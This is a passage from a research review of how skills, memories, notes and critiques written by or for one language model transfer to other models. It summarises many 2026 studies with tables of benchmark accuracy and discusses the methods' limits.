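General insights also helped more than raw records of earlier commands. GPT-5-mini averaged 52.3% on six benchmarks without memories, 53.4% with raw records and 56.0% with insights. In one failure, the agent copied a command from an old record, and the command crashed because the installed version of a library no longer accepted one of its options. The agent succeeded with an insight from the same source, which was to check the evaluation code and adapt to library changes. These comparisons tested transfer between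 tasks, not between models, but like the spreadsheet results, they suggest that detailed instructions are risky to reuse when they depend on the original circumstances.

Whether a skill helps can depend on the job as well as the model. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026), a skill for handling PDF files improved results by 11.7 points when it came from project managers' tasks and was used on such tasks. A version from data scientists' tasks improved results on that kind of task by 6.2 points. When the researchers swapped the two versions, results fell by 4.8 to 7.5 points.

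### What a retention ratio leaves out

*SkillAdam* (2026) measures transfer with a *retention ratio*, which is the target model's score with a skill divided by the source model's score with it. The study developed skills on GPT-5.5 using two methods, SkillOpt and SkillAdam, and gave them unchanged to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. In SkillOpt, a strong model makes a limited number of edits to a skill at a time and keeps them only if a validation score rises. SkillAdam also keeps a list of known problems and attempted solutions, and makes smaller edits when recent ones have helped some cases and hurt others.

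| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini, no skill | With SkillOpt skill (retention) | With SkillAdam skill (retention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 75.9% | 80.8% (92.6%) | 78.9% (90.2%) |
| Document images | 71.4% | 90.4% (99.1%) | 91.2% (98.8%) |
| Spreadsheets | 36.1% | 61.4% (76.1%) | 65.0% (80.1%) |
| Household chores | 73.1% | 66.4% (76.1%) | 82.8% (92.4%) |
| Mathematics | 14.7% | 28.2% (42.2%) | 33.1% (48.9%) |
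| Treasury documents | 22.1% | 51.2% (71.0%) | 55.8% (77.4%) |

SkillOpt's skills for spreadsheets and for household chores both have a retention ratio of 76.1%, but one raised the target model's score by 25.3 points and the other lowered it by 6.7. The ratio doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't include the target model's score without the skill.

A skill that adds little can therefore have a high retention ratio if the target was already good at the task. On general questions, GPT-5.4-mini with no skill scores 75.9%, which is already 86.7% of what GPT-5.5 scores with SkillAdam's skill. Giving the target the skill raises the ratio only to 90.2%. In mathematics the ratio is 48.9%, even though the skill more than doubled the target's score. Comparing gains instead of scores reverses the order. SkillAdam's skill for general questions gave the target 31% of the points that it gave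 GPT-5.5, and its mathematics skill gave 61%.

Eleven of these 12 transfers helped, judged by transfer gain. The gain from the SkillOpt skills can also be compared with the target's own-lesson gain, because Yang and colleagues had used SkillOpt directly on GPT-5.4-mini. The skill from GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.4-mini's own skill on spreadsheets (61.4% against 47.5%) and much worse on household chores (66.4% against 85.8%). The scores come from two separate studies, so smaller differences on the other benchmarks mean little.

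Yang and colleagues' own transfers, from GPT-5.4 to two smaller models, varied just as much. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4-mini gained 9.4 points from the larger model's skill and 11.4 from its own. The even smaller GPT-5.4-nano gained 3.0 points from the larger model's skill and 19.0 from its own. In mathematics, mini gained 4.5 points from the transferred skill and 18.1 from its own, but nano gained slightly more from the transferred skill (5.6 points) than from its own (4.0).

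### Whether a stronger model is a better source

WikiSkill's results allow a fairly clean comparison of sources, because Qwen-3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B both received skills from the same three models. The averages below cover the four benchmarks for which all three sources developed skills:

| Source of the skills | Source's score, no skill | Two targets' average score | Average without spreadsheets |
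|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.9% | 33.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 26.6% | 44.7% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 36.1% | 52.2% | 49.2% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 40.4% | 49.2% | 46.0% |

The strongest source model did not produce the best skills on either average. The weakest came last overall, but with its spreadsheet skills excluded, it matched the 27B model and beat Gemini.

Belikova and colleagues report a clearer advantage for weak sources. On workplace tasks, skills drawn from a single model's traces reached between 36.0% and 59.4%, and weaker source models generally provided more useful material. They suggest that imperfect attempts are more instructive. Skills drawn from several models' traces reached 73.1%, which fits the idea that seeing varied failures helps a skill's author tell problems with the task from the quirks of one model. However, the combined traces came from all the models and may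 have included the target's own, so some of the advantage could come from the target using its own lessons.

The memory experiment gives little evidence on whether stronger models are better sources. GPT-5-mini gained more from Qwen3-Coder's memories than from DeepSeek's, though Qwen3-Coder was the weakest of the three models, but the difference was only one point. SkillOpt and SkillAdam moved skills only from stronger models to weaker ones, so they didn't test whether a weak source would have done better.

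Part of the disagreement may come from who wrote the lesson. A weak model may give the author more basic mistakes to write about, but some of them result from the model's limits, and the author has to recognize which ones. In WikiSkill the small model was apparently the author, and on spreadsheets it wrote down workarounds. Belikova and colleagues used agents built on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to rewrite skills. The chess prompt drawn from Jev's errors likewise had a much stronger author.

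However, the evidence that the author model must be strong is mixed. When Faisal and colleagues replaced their GPT author models with small models, most or all of the benefit disappeared. Belikova and colleagues kept GPT-oss-120B as the model doing the tasks and compared four author models, each given up to five training tasks. For presentations, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the best skill, which scored 87.5%, compared with 79.3% when GPT-oss-120B wrote its own. For spreadsheets, those two models' skills both scored about 68%, while GPT-5.5's scored 56.1%. Each score is based on only three test tasks, so the ranking of author models is uncertain. The number of training tasks had a more consistent effect. All four models wrote better skills of both kinds from a varied set of tasks than from a single task.

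## Rewriting a lesson for the model that will read it

In WikiSkill, a small model's spreadsheet skills lowered Gemini's score by 32 points, but nobody had adapted the skills to Gemini first. Several studies test whether editing the text can fix such failures without training the target model. Some correct the advice after comparing the target's work with a stronger model's. Others rewrite it to suit a description of the target, or build shared notes from several models' attempts at the same problem. All of these studies measure task accuracy rather than conduct.

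### Comparing a strong run with a weak one

Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Transfer*, start with published skills that already help a strong agent. They suspect that the strong agent adds steps the skill leaves out, such as inspecting a file before editing it, and that a weaker agent skips them. Their method finds the missing steps and writes them into the skill:

1. The strong agent attempts 20 training tasks with the original skill, up to five times each, and the method keeps the tasks it solves. The weak agent attempts the same tasks with the same skill.
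2. A model reduces each pair of runs to two short lists of steps. Every step gets one of six roles (setup, execute, validate, recover, output or other) and a short name for the specific technique.
3. A "diagnoser" compares the lists and looks for five kinds of gap: a missing step, a step done less thoroughly, an extra step that fails, steps in a different order, and a skill that the weak agent did not load. It then groups gaps that recur across tasks.
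4. A "patcher" edits the skill to close the gaps, for example by adding a required step or forbidding an action. The weak agent then tries again. After up to six rounds, the method keeps the version that scores highest on 30 validation tasks.

Lan and colleagues measure the difference between two runs with *graph edit distance*, the lowest total cost of matching one list of steps to the other. Pairing two steps costs nothing if both role and name match, 0.5 if only the role matches, 0.75 if only the name matches, and 1 if neither does. A step without a partner costs 1, and the pairs must follow the order of both runs. Dividing the total by the number of steps in the two runs makes long and short runs comparable. In the paper's example, each run has five steps and the cheapest matching costs 4.0, so the normalized distance is

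4.0 / (5 + 5) = 0.40

A total of 4.0 could come from three pairs that match in neither respect and two that match only in role. The scale nominally runs from 0 to 1, but two runs of equal length can never score above 0.5, because pairing two unrelated steps adds 1 to the total while leaving both unpaired adds 2. The two runs in the example therefore had little in common.

A spreadsheet task illustrates what the diagnoser looks for. GPT-4.1-mini loaded the skill, read the request, wrote and ran a script, recalculated the workbook and saved it. The recalculation reported no errors, but it could not have found any because the workbook contained no formulas. An early patch made such recalculations more common, but the model often stopped after recalculating. In another task it did read back some results, but from row 4 when the answers were in row 3. The diagnoser then proposed a stricter rule,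 under which the agent must reopen the saved file and check specific cells, including one that should not have changed, before treating the task as finished.

### What the patches repaired

The original skills raised the strong agents' pass rates by 1.3 to 8.5 points. For the weaker agents, they did worse than no skill in six of eight cases, by 6 to 12 points:

| Weak agent and task | No skill | Original skill | EvoSkill | Patched skill |
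|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, spreadsheets | 15.5% | 25.5% | 36.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, spreadsheets | 48.0% | 39.5% | 50.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, spreadsheets | 22.0% | 15.5% | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Treasury documents | 17.1% | 8.6% | 14.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Treasury documents | 21.4% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, data analysis | 74.7% | 68.7% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
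| GPT-5.4-mini, data analysis | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, data analysis | 19.3% | 7.3% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The patched skill had the highest pass rate in all eight cases, though it tied in one. It beat the original skill by 4.7 to 23 points, but much of that gain only undid the harm the original had done. Compared with using no skill, the patched skill raised GPT-4.1-mini's pass rate on spreadsheets by 33 points. The other seven gains ranged from 1.5 points, or one extra question out of 70, to 8.7 points.

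EvoSkill, a rival method, revises the same original skill using only the weak agent's failures. Its revised skills worked better than having no skill in five of the eight cases, so a model's own errors were often enough to repair an unsuitable skill. Patches based on a comparison with the strong agent did even better, most clearly for GPT-4.1-mini on spreadsheets and for the two Qwen models.

The patches also made the weak agents work more like the strong one. In seven of the eight cases, the distance between the weak and strong agents' runs was smallest with the patched skill. But working more like the strong agent did not always improve results. The original spreadsheet skill cut GPT-5.4-mini's distance from 0.227 to 0.111, but its pass rate fell by 8.5 points. Some of that drop in distance may have occurred only because both agents now began by loading the skill.

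### Whether the patches suit one model or all of them

Lan and colleagues also gave the patched spreadsheet skills to the strong agent, GPT-5.4. It had passed 59.0% of the tasks with no skill and 67.5% with the original skill. It passed 76.5% with the skill patched for GPT-4.1-mini and 81.3% with the one patched for GPT-5.4-mini. That last skill raised GPT-5.4's pass rate by 22.3 points over having no skill, but raised GPT-5.4-mini's by only 3.5.

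This suggests that the patches made the advice more explicit rather than tailoring it to one model. Lan and colleagues argue that GPT-5.4 performs the missing steps inconsistently, so it also benefits from having them written down. Their patches describe what a strong agent does when it succeeds, so they are less likely to hinder a strong agent than the harmful skills in WikiSkill, which recorded a small model's workarounds.

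Some of the edits corrected the skill. The original required Excel formulas for every calculation, even though some users ask for fixed values. The patched version makes the choice depend on the request, which should help any model. Other edits, such as a warning not to overwrite sheets with names like "Desired Results", seem specific to these tasks. The training tasks came from the same benchmark as the test tasks, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the benchmark.

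The patched skills also helped outside the original benchmark, on a set of 250 questions about tables. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 44.4% with the original skill to 69.2%, and GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 75.6% to 77.6%. Without a no-skill score, we can't tell how much of these gains came from undoing harm done by the original skill. Swapping the patched skills between the two weak models would test more directly whether each patch is specific to its model. If each model did as well with the other's version as with its own, the patches would be general improvements.

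### Different rules for different failures

*Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models need different advice. It tests the same principles for household tasks written at three levels of detail. The short version of one rule is to search every surface and container once before revisiting any, while the longest lists six steps with sample commands. Qwen3-4B did best with the middle version, and the 14B and 32B models did best with the longest. The 8B model did best with no advice, because the advice interrupted its short, effective sequences of actions. Gemma3-4B did best with the short version, so size alone did not determine which version worked best. The longer versions also add information, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of wording from that of content.

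Yu and colleagues then built a system, MASA, that rewrites a shared set of skills for each target model. It starts from a profile of the target's size, training, strengths and weaknesses. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads this profile along with the target's failed runs and rewrites the skills. The target tries each new version, and its success rate guides the search, with a penalty for actions that change nothing. The search covers general rules first and then rules for each type of task.

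On a simulated shopping site, the search found that the four models failed to match colors for different reasons, and it wrote a different rule for each:

| Target | Main failure | Rule it received |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Guessed that similar colors would do | Match the color exactly or leave |
| Qwen3-8B | Gave up on products too easily | Buy a close match for partial credit |
| Qwen3-14B | Spent too many steps on unsuitable products | Leave after one step without an exact match |
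| Qwen3-32B | Mishandled coded names such as "d01green" | Compare parts of the name by a fixed procedure |

Each rule corrects the model it was written for, but the rule for the 4B model would probably hurt the 8B model, which already leaves too soon. Making that rule more explicit would not help, because its advice is wrong for the 8B model.

The larger models also wrote out long reasoning before many of their actions and used up the time allowed for shopping. The 14B model wrote long reasoning in 97% of its steps, and the 4B model never did. Without skills, the 14B model completed 2.8% of the tasks and the 4B model completed 23.0%. MASA's skills raised the 14B model to 29.2% and the 4B model to 26.4%. When Yu and colleagues replaced the general rules that the search found with DeepSeek's single-attempt versions, the 14B model dropped to 10.2%, while the 4B model still reached 23.4%.

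A profile alone was not enough to produce good advice. The table compares the shared skills with a version that DeepSeek rewrote once from the profile and with the version found by the search:

| Target and task | No skill | Shared skills | Rewritten once | Found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, household | 17.1% | 20.0% | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, household | 32.1% | 25.0% | 27.1% | 57.9% |
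| Qwen3-14B, household | 37.9% | 42.1% | 44.3% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, household | 36.4% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 65.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, shopping | 23.0% | 19.4% | 19.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, shopping | 4.6% | 6.0% | 4.4% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, shopping | 2.8% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, shopping | 6.6% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 34.6% |

The single rewrite did worse than no skill in five of the eight cases, while the search produced the best result in all eight. This is not surprising, because the profiles are vague. The one for Qwen3-4B lists "limited reasoning depth due to small parameter count" as a weakness, which tells an author little about what to change. The target's failures show this much more clearly.

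However, the search also learned about the tasks, so some of the improvement might have carried over to every model. Yu and colleagues did not report how each finished set of skills worked on the other models. On information-seeking questions, the search beat the best alternative by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average.

### Contrasting several models' attempts

*MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove one model's habits from a lesson by comparing different models' attempts at the same problem. The strongest model's attempt is the reference unless it fails and another model succeeds, in which case the successful attempt is used instead. An author model, normally the strongest one, compares each other attempt with the reference and writes short rules on what to enforce and what to avoid. For example, when one attempt at a probability problem treated dependent events as independent,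 the resulting rule was to analyze the cases explicitly. The system labels each rule with the type of problem and the two models compared.

When a model is given a new problem, the system searches a shared memory bank for rules about that type of problem, keeps those from comparisons that included this model, and retrieves the most relevant ones. Because every rule a model receives is based partly on its own attempts, this is a less demanding test than giving it a lesson drawn entirely from another model.

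Chang and colleagues compared these rules with ordinary memories, which summarize how a single model solved earlier problems. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and the average over four tests of mathematics and programming:

| Memory given to the target | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, average | Llama-3-8B, MATH500 | Llama-3-8B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
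| None | 52.2% | 57.1% | 27.4% | 41.7% |
| Its own | 60.0% | 59.8% | 29.2% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B's | 50.6% | 55.0% | 18.8% | 36.3% |
| Contrast between its own attempts | 58.4% | 67.5% | 23.6% | 45.0% |
| Contrast with Qwen2.5-32B | 67.0% | 71.6% | 42.4% | 53.9% |

On MATH500, the 7B model gained 7.8 points from its own lessons but lost 1.6 with the 32B model's memories. Llama, from another model family, lost 8.6 points with the 32B model's memories on MATH500 and 16.4 on easier mathematics problems. The stronger model's experience was therefore less useful than the target's own, even though that model was much better at the tasks.

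Rules written by contrasting the two models' attempts turned these losses into gains, but part of the improvement came from the change of format. On HumanEval, a programming test, the 7B model scored 42.7% with no memory, 73.3% with rules from contrasting its own attempts and 74.4% with the cross-model rules, so almost all of the gain was available without a second model. On MATH500, however, the 7B model gained 14.8 points from the cross-model rules and only 6.2 from rules based on its own attempts.

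Another experiment swapped the reference and the other attempt, so that the rules recommended what the reference had avoided. On a second programming test, the 7B model scored 47.9% with no memory, 57.6% with the normal rules and 52.9% with the swapped ones. The swapped rules thus gave about half the gain of the normal ones. Some pairs may have contained two correct or two incorrect attempts, and swapping those would matter less. Even so, some of the benefit probably comes from reminders about the topic rather than knowing which attempt was better.

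Llama's MATH500 score also depended on its partner. It was 42.4% with the 32B model and 30.4% with Qwen2.5-7B. Two weak models will often both fail a hard problem, which leaves no correct attempt to draw a lesson from.

### Sharing experience between agents

*XferAgent* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) built a larger shared memory of many agents' successes and failures. Before sharing an entry, the system removes the original task, the answer and the full record of the run. For a new task, it looks for relevant entries and takes into account how often agents succeeded with those entries in their prompts. As an agent gains experience with an entry, its own results count for more than the other agents'. A high success rate does not show that an entry helped, because an entry that comes up mostly on easy tasks will also have a high rate.

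XferAgent scored highest on all the main benchmarks, but most of these tests provide little evidence about transfer between models, because the agents in each test ran on the same model. On GAIA, a test of research and tool use, agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna solved 48.2% of the tasks without memory and 52.2% with XferAgent. Five other memory systems scored between 41.9% and 47.5%, all worse than using no memory.

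The household tasks did involve a change of model. A 27B model extracted lessons from runs by Qwen3.5-9B, and Qwen3.8-27B used them. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate rose from 84.7% to 88.7%, or 11 more of the 274 tasks. AgentKB, a simpler system that looks up similar entries without XferAgent's network of links, reached 88.3%, one task fewer. A weaker model's experience may have helped a stronger one, but XferAgent's more elaborate selection added almost nothing.

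Random variation is also large in these experiments. In a test on 45 GAIA tasks, four changes to XferAgent's default settings had no effect on which memories the agents received, yet accuracy fell by 6.7 to 11.1 points. Small differences between memory systems are therefore weak evidence without repeated runs.

### Rewording the same information

*Rosetta Memory* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts notes that one model leaves for another while they work on a question together. The notes contain evidence about that question, not lessons from past errors, so the study tests only whether presentation affects what the receiving model can use. Two small trained models rewrite the notes. One turns them into neutral facts, and the other presents those facts according to a profile of the receiving model.

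In one example, the question is which of two films has the younger director, and the notes give the directors' birth years as 1965 and 1966. GPT-5.4-nano gets a terse list of the facts and an instruction to answer with a title. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets instructions to link each film to its director and then compare the years. Gemini 2.5 Flash gets a small table.

Before rewriting, models scored 13.7 points higher with their own notes than with other models' notes on one set of questions, and 25.9 points higher on another. The scores measured how closely the wording of an answer matched the correct one. Rewriting reduced both gaps to about zero and raised the average score from 29.7 to 57.3 on the first set and from 38.8 to 75.1 on the second. These comparisons used only 34 questions from each set, but each question covered all 49 pairings of seven models.

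Profiles seem to matter more in Rosetta Memory than in DeepSeek's single rewrites. When the researchers replaced the individual profiles with one shared label, the score on HotpotQA, a set of two-step questions, fell from 65.8 to 46.0, below the 53.1 that models scored with unprocessed notes. One explanation is that Rosetta Memory was trained on successful runs to use a profile, while DeepSeek was not. Yu and colleagues' findings fit this explanation. They trained a 4B model on the results of their searches, and it rewrote skills for new household tasks better than the much larger DeepSeek did. Removing the profile made its rewrites worse.

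The rewriting still failed in some cases. Yang and colleagues looked at each of six target models' worst result across several sequences of source models. Rosetta Memory improved that result for four of the six models on HotpotQA and three on the other dataset. Sometimes the rewriter shortened a note so much that the note lost a fact the target needed.

*SkVM* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats a skill like a program that needs compiling for each machine. Its system adapts skills to the abilities of eight models and turns some steps into code. It cut token use by up to 40% and raised task completion, but those gains come from changes to both the text and how agents run the skills.

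### Costs and limits

The methods differ mainly in how much work each new target model requires:

| Method | What it needs | Work for each new target |
|---|---|---|
| Skill Transfer | A strong agent and tasks it can solve | Up to about 330 runs by the target |
| MASA's search | A profile, a strong author and automatic scoring | About 6,000 scored runs for the household rules alone |
| MASA's trained rewriter | A profile and results from earlier searches | A profile and one rewrite |
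| MemCollab | Problems with checkable answers and a second model | An attempt at each training problem, 1,000 for each mathematics test |
| XferAgent | Scored past runs | None, but its own results accumulate |
| Rosetta Memory | Two trained rewriters | A profile |

The figures for Skill Transfer and MASA's search are calculated from their published settings and exclude the resources used to analyze the runs. Each MemCollab comparison used about 930 tokens, while an ordinary memory used 563. Profiles require few resources, but Lan and colleagues point out that developers often lack the necessary details about closed models.

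A developer who can do hundreds of scored runs could write a new lesson for the target model instead of repairing an old one. SkillOpt does this without comparing against a stronger agent's runs. Yang and colleagues found that its skills matched or beat every alternative they tested, including skills a model wrote in one attempt, in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness. Neither Lan's nor Yu's team compared a repaired skill with one written from scratch for the same target, so it is unclear how much the original skill contributed.

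Rewriting a lesson cannot give the target model an ability it lacks. Lan and colleagues expect their method to fix skipped steps but not failures that come from a model's limits. Even with a patched skill, GPT-4.1-mini answered only 18.6% of the questions about Treasury documents, while GPT-5.4 answered 57.1% with the original. MASA's search also helped Qwen3-4B less than the larger models on household tasks. On the hardest scenarios in a test of everyday app tasks, MemCollab's rules raised GPT-5-mini's score from zero to 50%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano stayed at zero.

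## Critiques passed between stronger and weaker models

A model can critique a target model by commenting on the target's own answer, or by turning mistakes from elsewhere into general advice that the target reads before a new problem. A comment on the target's own answer addresses an error the target may have made, so it matters less whether the two models usually make the same mistakes. General advice fully tests transfer because the model that wrote it never saw the target's mistakes. The results in this section measure task accuracy or errors found, not honesty or sycophancy.

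### An early comparison at Google

In *Social Learning* (2023), Mohtashami, Hartmann and colleagues studied models that teach each other in words. A teacher model had labeled examples of a task but could not share them because they might contain private messages. Instead, it could write an instruction for the student model or invent new examples. In their summary of the work, Mohtashami and Hartmann (2024) report that 16 invented examples worked about as well as the originals on most tasks. Spam detection was an exception, perhaps because the teacher tended to invent only legitimate messages.

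Written instructions also helped, bringing the student to about the accuracy it reached with the original examples. They did better than invented examples on every task except grade-school math, predicting the last word of a passage, and a word puzzle, where invented examples did better. The teacher sometimes failed to write a good instruction, for example when the answer needed a complicated format.

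The teacher and student were both PaLM 2-S, and the lessons came from labeled examples rather than from mistakes. The experiments therefore show that a model can explain a task to a copy of itself, but not that its lessons help a model that makes different mistakes.

### Notes from a frontier model to smaller ones

*Artifact Distillation* uses a stronger teacher, Claude Opus 4.5, and leaves the students' weights unchanged:

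1. Opus solves a training problem and writes one or more notes. Each note has a trigger, which says when it applies, and a piece of advice.
2. If the answer was not fully correct, Opus sees the right one, works out where it went wrong and writes new notes to replace the first ones.
3. In an optional cleaning step, Opus reads the whole bank of notes and rejects any that are duplicates, trivial, too specific or too vague to act on.
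4. For a new problem, the student first sees only the triggers and picks the notes it wants. It then starts afresh with the problem and the full text of those notes.

Opus never sees a student's answers, so one bank can serve any model. The researchers chose four tasks on which Opus was well ahead of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5: sorting words into hidden groups, competition math, working out the pieces that result from cutting a shape, and matching the columns of two tables when one table's column names are meaningless codes. Opus wrote 243 notes from 77 training problems. The table shows average scores over five runs, without notes and then with the uncleaned bank:

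| Model | Word groups | Math | Shapes | Columns | All 119 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 67.6 → 66.6 | 55.9 → 55.2 | 58.7 → 70.7 | 49.8 → 67.5 | 58.0 → 65.1 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 87.7 → 89.3 | 58.6 → 53.8 | 64.7 → 72.0 | 69.8 → 73.3 | 70.3 → 72.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.2 → 77.8 | 86.0 → 88.2 | 88.2 → 88.6 | 40.8 → 67.1 | 73.0 → 80.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 91.6 → 89.7 | 94.5 → 96.6 | 82.0 → 90.0 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 86.9 → 89.5 |

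Haiku gained a lot on two tasks and nothing on the other two. The size of Opus's lead doesn't explain this. Haiku trailed Opus by 24 points on word groups and 23 on shapes, yet the notes closed half the gap on shapes and none of it on word groups. They also closed none of the gap on math, which was the widest at 39 points.

One possible reason is that some notes changed how Haiku worked, while others described what it already did. One of the notes it picked most often for shapes was to trace each region's boundary and count its corners. Haiku did this in 23% of its answers without notes and in 46% with them. On the column task, Haiku stopped too early without notes, giving an average of 2.2 matches per problem when the correct answer had 3.2. With notes it gave 3.2 on average, and more of them were right. The note it picked most often for word groups was to look for a hidden word that goes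 with every item, such as "room", but 87% of Haiku's answers without notes already did that. The math notes did contain new techniques, but each suited only a few problems, and Haiku picked no notes in 75% of runs.

The researchers conclude that, to help, a note must apply to many problems and supply a step the student is missing. In the terms of Ren and colleagues' inequality, the word-group note was often active but had a fix rate near zero, while the math notes were seldom active. Qwen's results also fit this conclusion, since it gained 26 points on the column task, the only task it was weak on, and almost nothing elsewhere.

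Cleaning the bank reduced Haiku's overall gain from 7.1 points to 3.9. The judge rejected 74 notes, 58 of them as duplicates. On the column task, it removed three of the four notes Haiku had picked most often because they repeated the fourth. Haiku then picked contradictory notes more often, with advice to match columns by their shared values in one and reminders that matching columns need not share any in others. On the shapes task, 38% of the rejected duplicates contained a concrete example, compared with 16% of the notes that were kept. Qwen, however, did slightly better with the cleaned bank, so repetition may help one model but not another.

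It is unclear how much of the gains come from Opus's mistakes. The study traces one popular note per task back to the problem that prompted it, and Opus had solved all four of those problems on the first attempt. The study doesn't compare notes written after errors with notes written after successes. It also doesn't test a bank that Haiku wrote for itself or a control with generic advice. The gains are therefore better evidence for the transfer of a strong model's procedures than for the transfer of lessons from its errors.

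### Small models' mistakes as warnings for larger ones

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICL*, worked in the opposite direction, with mistakes from small models and a large model as the reader. Their method, CritICL, starts by building a bank of critiques:

1. Three small models each answer about 15,000 training problems five times. The problems come from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The program keeps the wrong answers.
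2. GPT-4o-mini gives each wrong answer up to five labels for the type of failure, such as a skipped step or a misused formula. It also writes a short critique that explains the mistake and how to fix it, without giving the full solution.
3. For the "static" version, the program finds the types of failure that are most common among the small models and picks up to five wrong answers that illustrate them. The large model reads these answers and their critiques before every question.
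4. In the "dynamic" version, the large model first predicts how it might go wrong on a particular question, and the program picks critiques to match.

In one case from the bank, a model had to find the difference between the largest and smallest of 3/7, 4/3, 11/8 and 6/16. It chose 4/3 as the largest, although 11/8 is slightly larger, and answered 23/24 instead of 1. A search for similar questions would find other fraction problems, but CritICL looks for other mistaken comparisons, such as a geometry problem in which a model misjudged which region was largest.

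The small models supply only the mistakes here, and GPT-4o-mini writes the critiques, much as GPT models wrote the advice for Faisal and colleagues' small models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 80.5% on MATH and 93.8% on GSM8K with five ordinary worked examples in its prompt, and 84.0% and 95.4% with the static critiques. Longer prompts are unlikely to explain the gain, because the two kinds of prompt differed in length by only about 5% in the token counts for the 32B model. The dynamic version, which predicts the failures on each question, did slightly worse than the static one.

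Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to models failing in similar ways. When they ranked types of failure by how common they were, the ranking for the small Qwen models combined correlated at 0.91 with the ranking for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 0.46 for the small Llama models. Comparing critiques from the two families tests this explanation fairly directly. On three math tests, critiques of Llama's mistakes raised Qwen2.5-72B's average by 1.5 points over ordinary examples, and critiques of the small Qwen models' mistakes raised it by 2.8. For Llama 3.1 70B, the gains were 1.6 points with Qwen's mistakes and 2.9 with Llama's. Critiques of the other family's mistakes therefore gave about half the gain of critiques from the same family. The study didn't test critiques of the target model's own mistakes, so their effect is unknown.

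Changing the subject had a similar but smaller effect. Wu and colleagues built a second bank from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and tried each bank on both subjects. The first row comes from their other experiments:

| In the prompt | Math tests | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary examples | 56.3% | 68.6% |
| Critiques from the other subject | 58.4% | 72.6% |
| Critiques from both subjects | 59.5% | 74.1% |
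| Critiques from the same subject | 59.7% | 74.4% |

Critiques from the other subject still produced roughly two-thirds of the gain. Wu and colleagues suggest that warnings about missed constraints or skipped steps apply in any subject, unlike warnings about a particular formula.

The paper's exact figures are open to doubt. The 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, has 30 problems, so a single deterministic run could score 23.3% or 26.7%, but not the 24.6% reported for Qwen2.5-72B. The paper also gives two different MATH scores, 76.1% and 67.2%, for Llama 3.1 70B with critiques from its own family. The starting scores look low as well. Qwen2.5-32B scores 42.1% on MATH without examples, while in *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) a 1.5B model from the same series reached 55.6% on a subset of those problems when it could refine its answers. The order of the conditions is plausible and consistent,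 but the sizes of the differences need an independent check.

### Comments on the target's own answer

Evidence is mixed on whether a different model is a better critic than the model that produced the work, which may miss its own errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 Korean-language programs, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Opus, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models each reviewed them in a fresh session. On F1, which rewards finding errors and penalizes false alarms, GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% and Opus 28.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% to 27.0%, depending on whether it saw the original request.

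One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus. But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Opus rather than from combining different models. Opus had planted the errors on purpose, whereas an outside critic should help most with mistakes that a model makes without noticing. Song also could not check the records of Opus's reviews against Opus's raw output.

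*ACT as Human* (2025) tested critics on natural errors. GPT-4o answered questions about medical images with 70% accuracy, and a critic chose the most doubtful 30% of answers for people to correct. GPT-4o caught 160 wrong answers as its own critic, while five other models caught between 149 and 170, and random selection caught 85. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), by contrast, most models were no better, and often worse, at judging their own reasoning about audio than other models' reasoning. Only two were better at judging their own.

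A model may be unable to fix an error even after another model finds it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the small Phi-4-mini commented on answers by the larger Phi-4, which then revised them. Accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, but from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which checks whether a reply follows instructions such as a word limit. Jin and colleagues call IFEval an alignment test, but it provides little evidence about honesty. Qwen3-1.7B solved only 40% of 60 competition problems, yet its comments raised Qwen3-8B's score on them from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems.

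A weak critic can thus help a stronger model, but the study has no condition in which the stronger model revises its answer without a critique or with its own, so some of the gain might have come from revising alone. *RefCritic* (2025) includes a self-critique condition. A 14B model trained as a critic raised the accuracy of the stronger model QwQ by 1.1% over QwQ's own critiques, with 32 sampled answers for each method. This small advantage may come from the critic's special training, which QwQ lacked.

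### Training on another model's critiques

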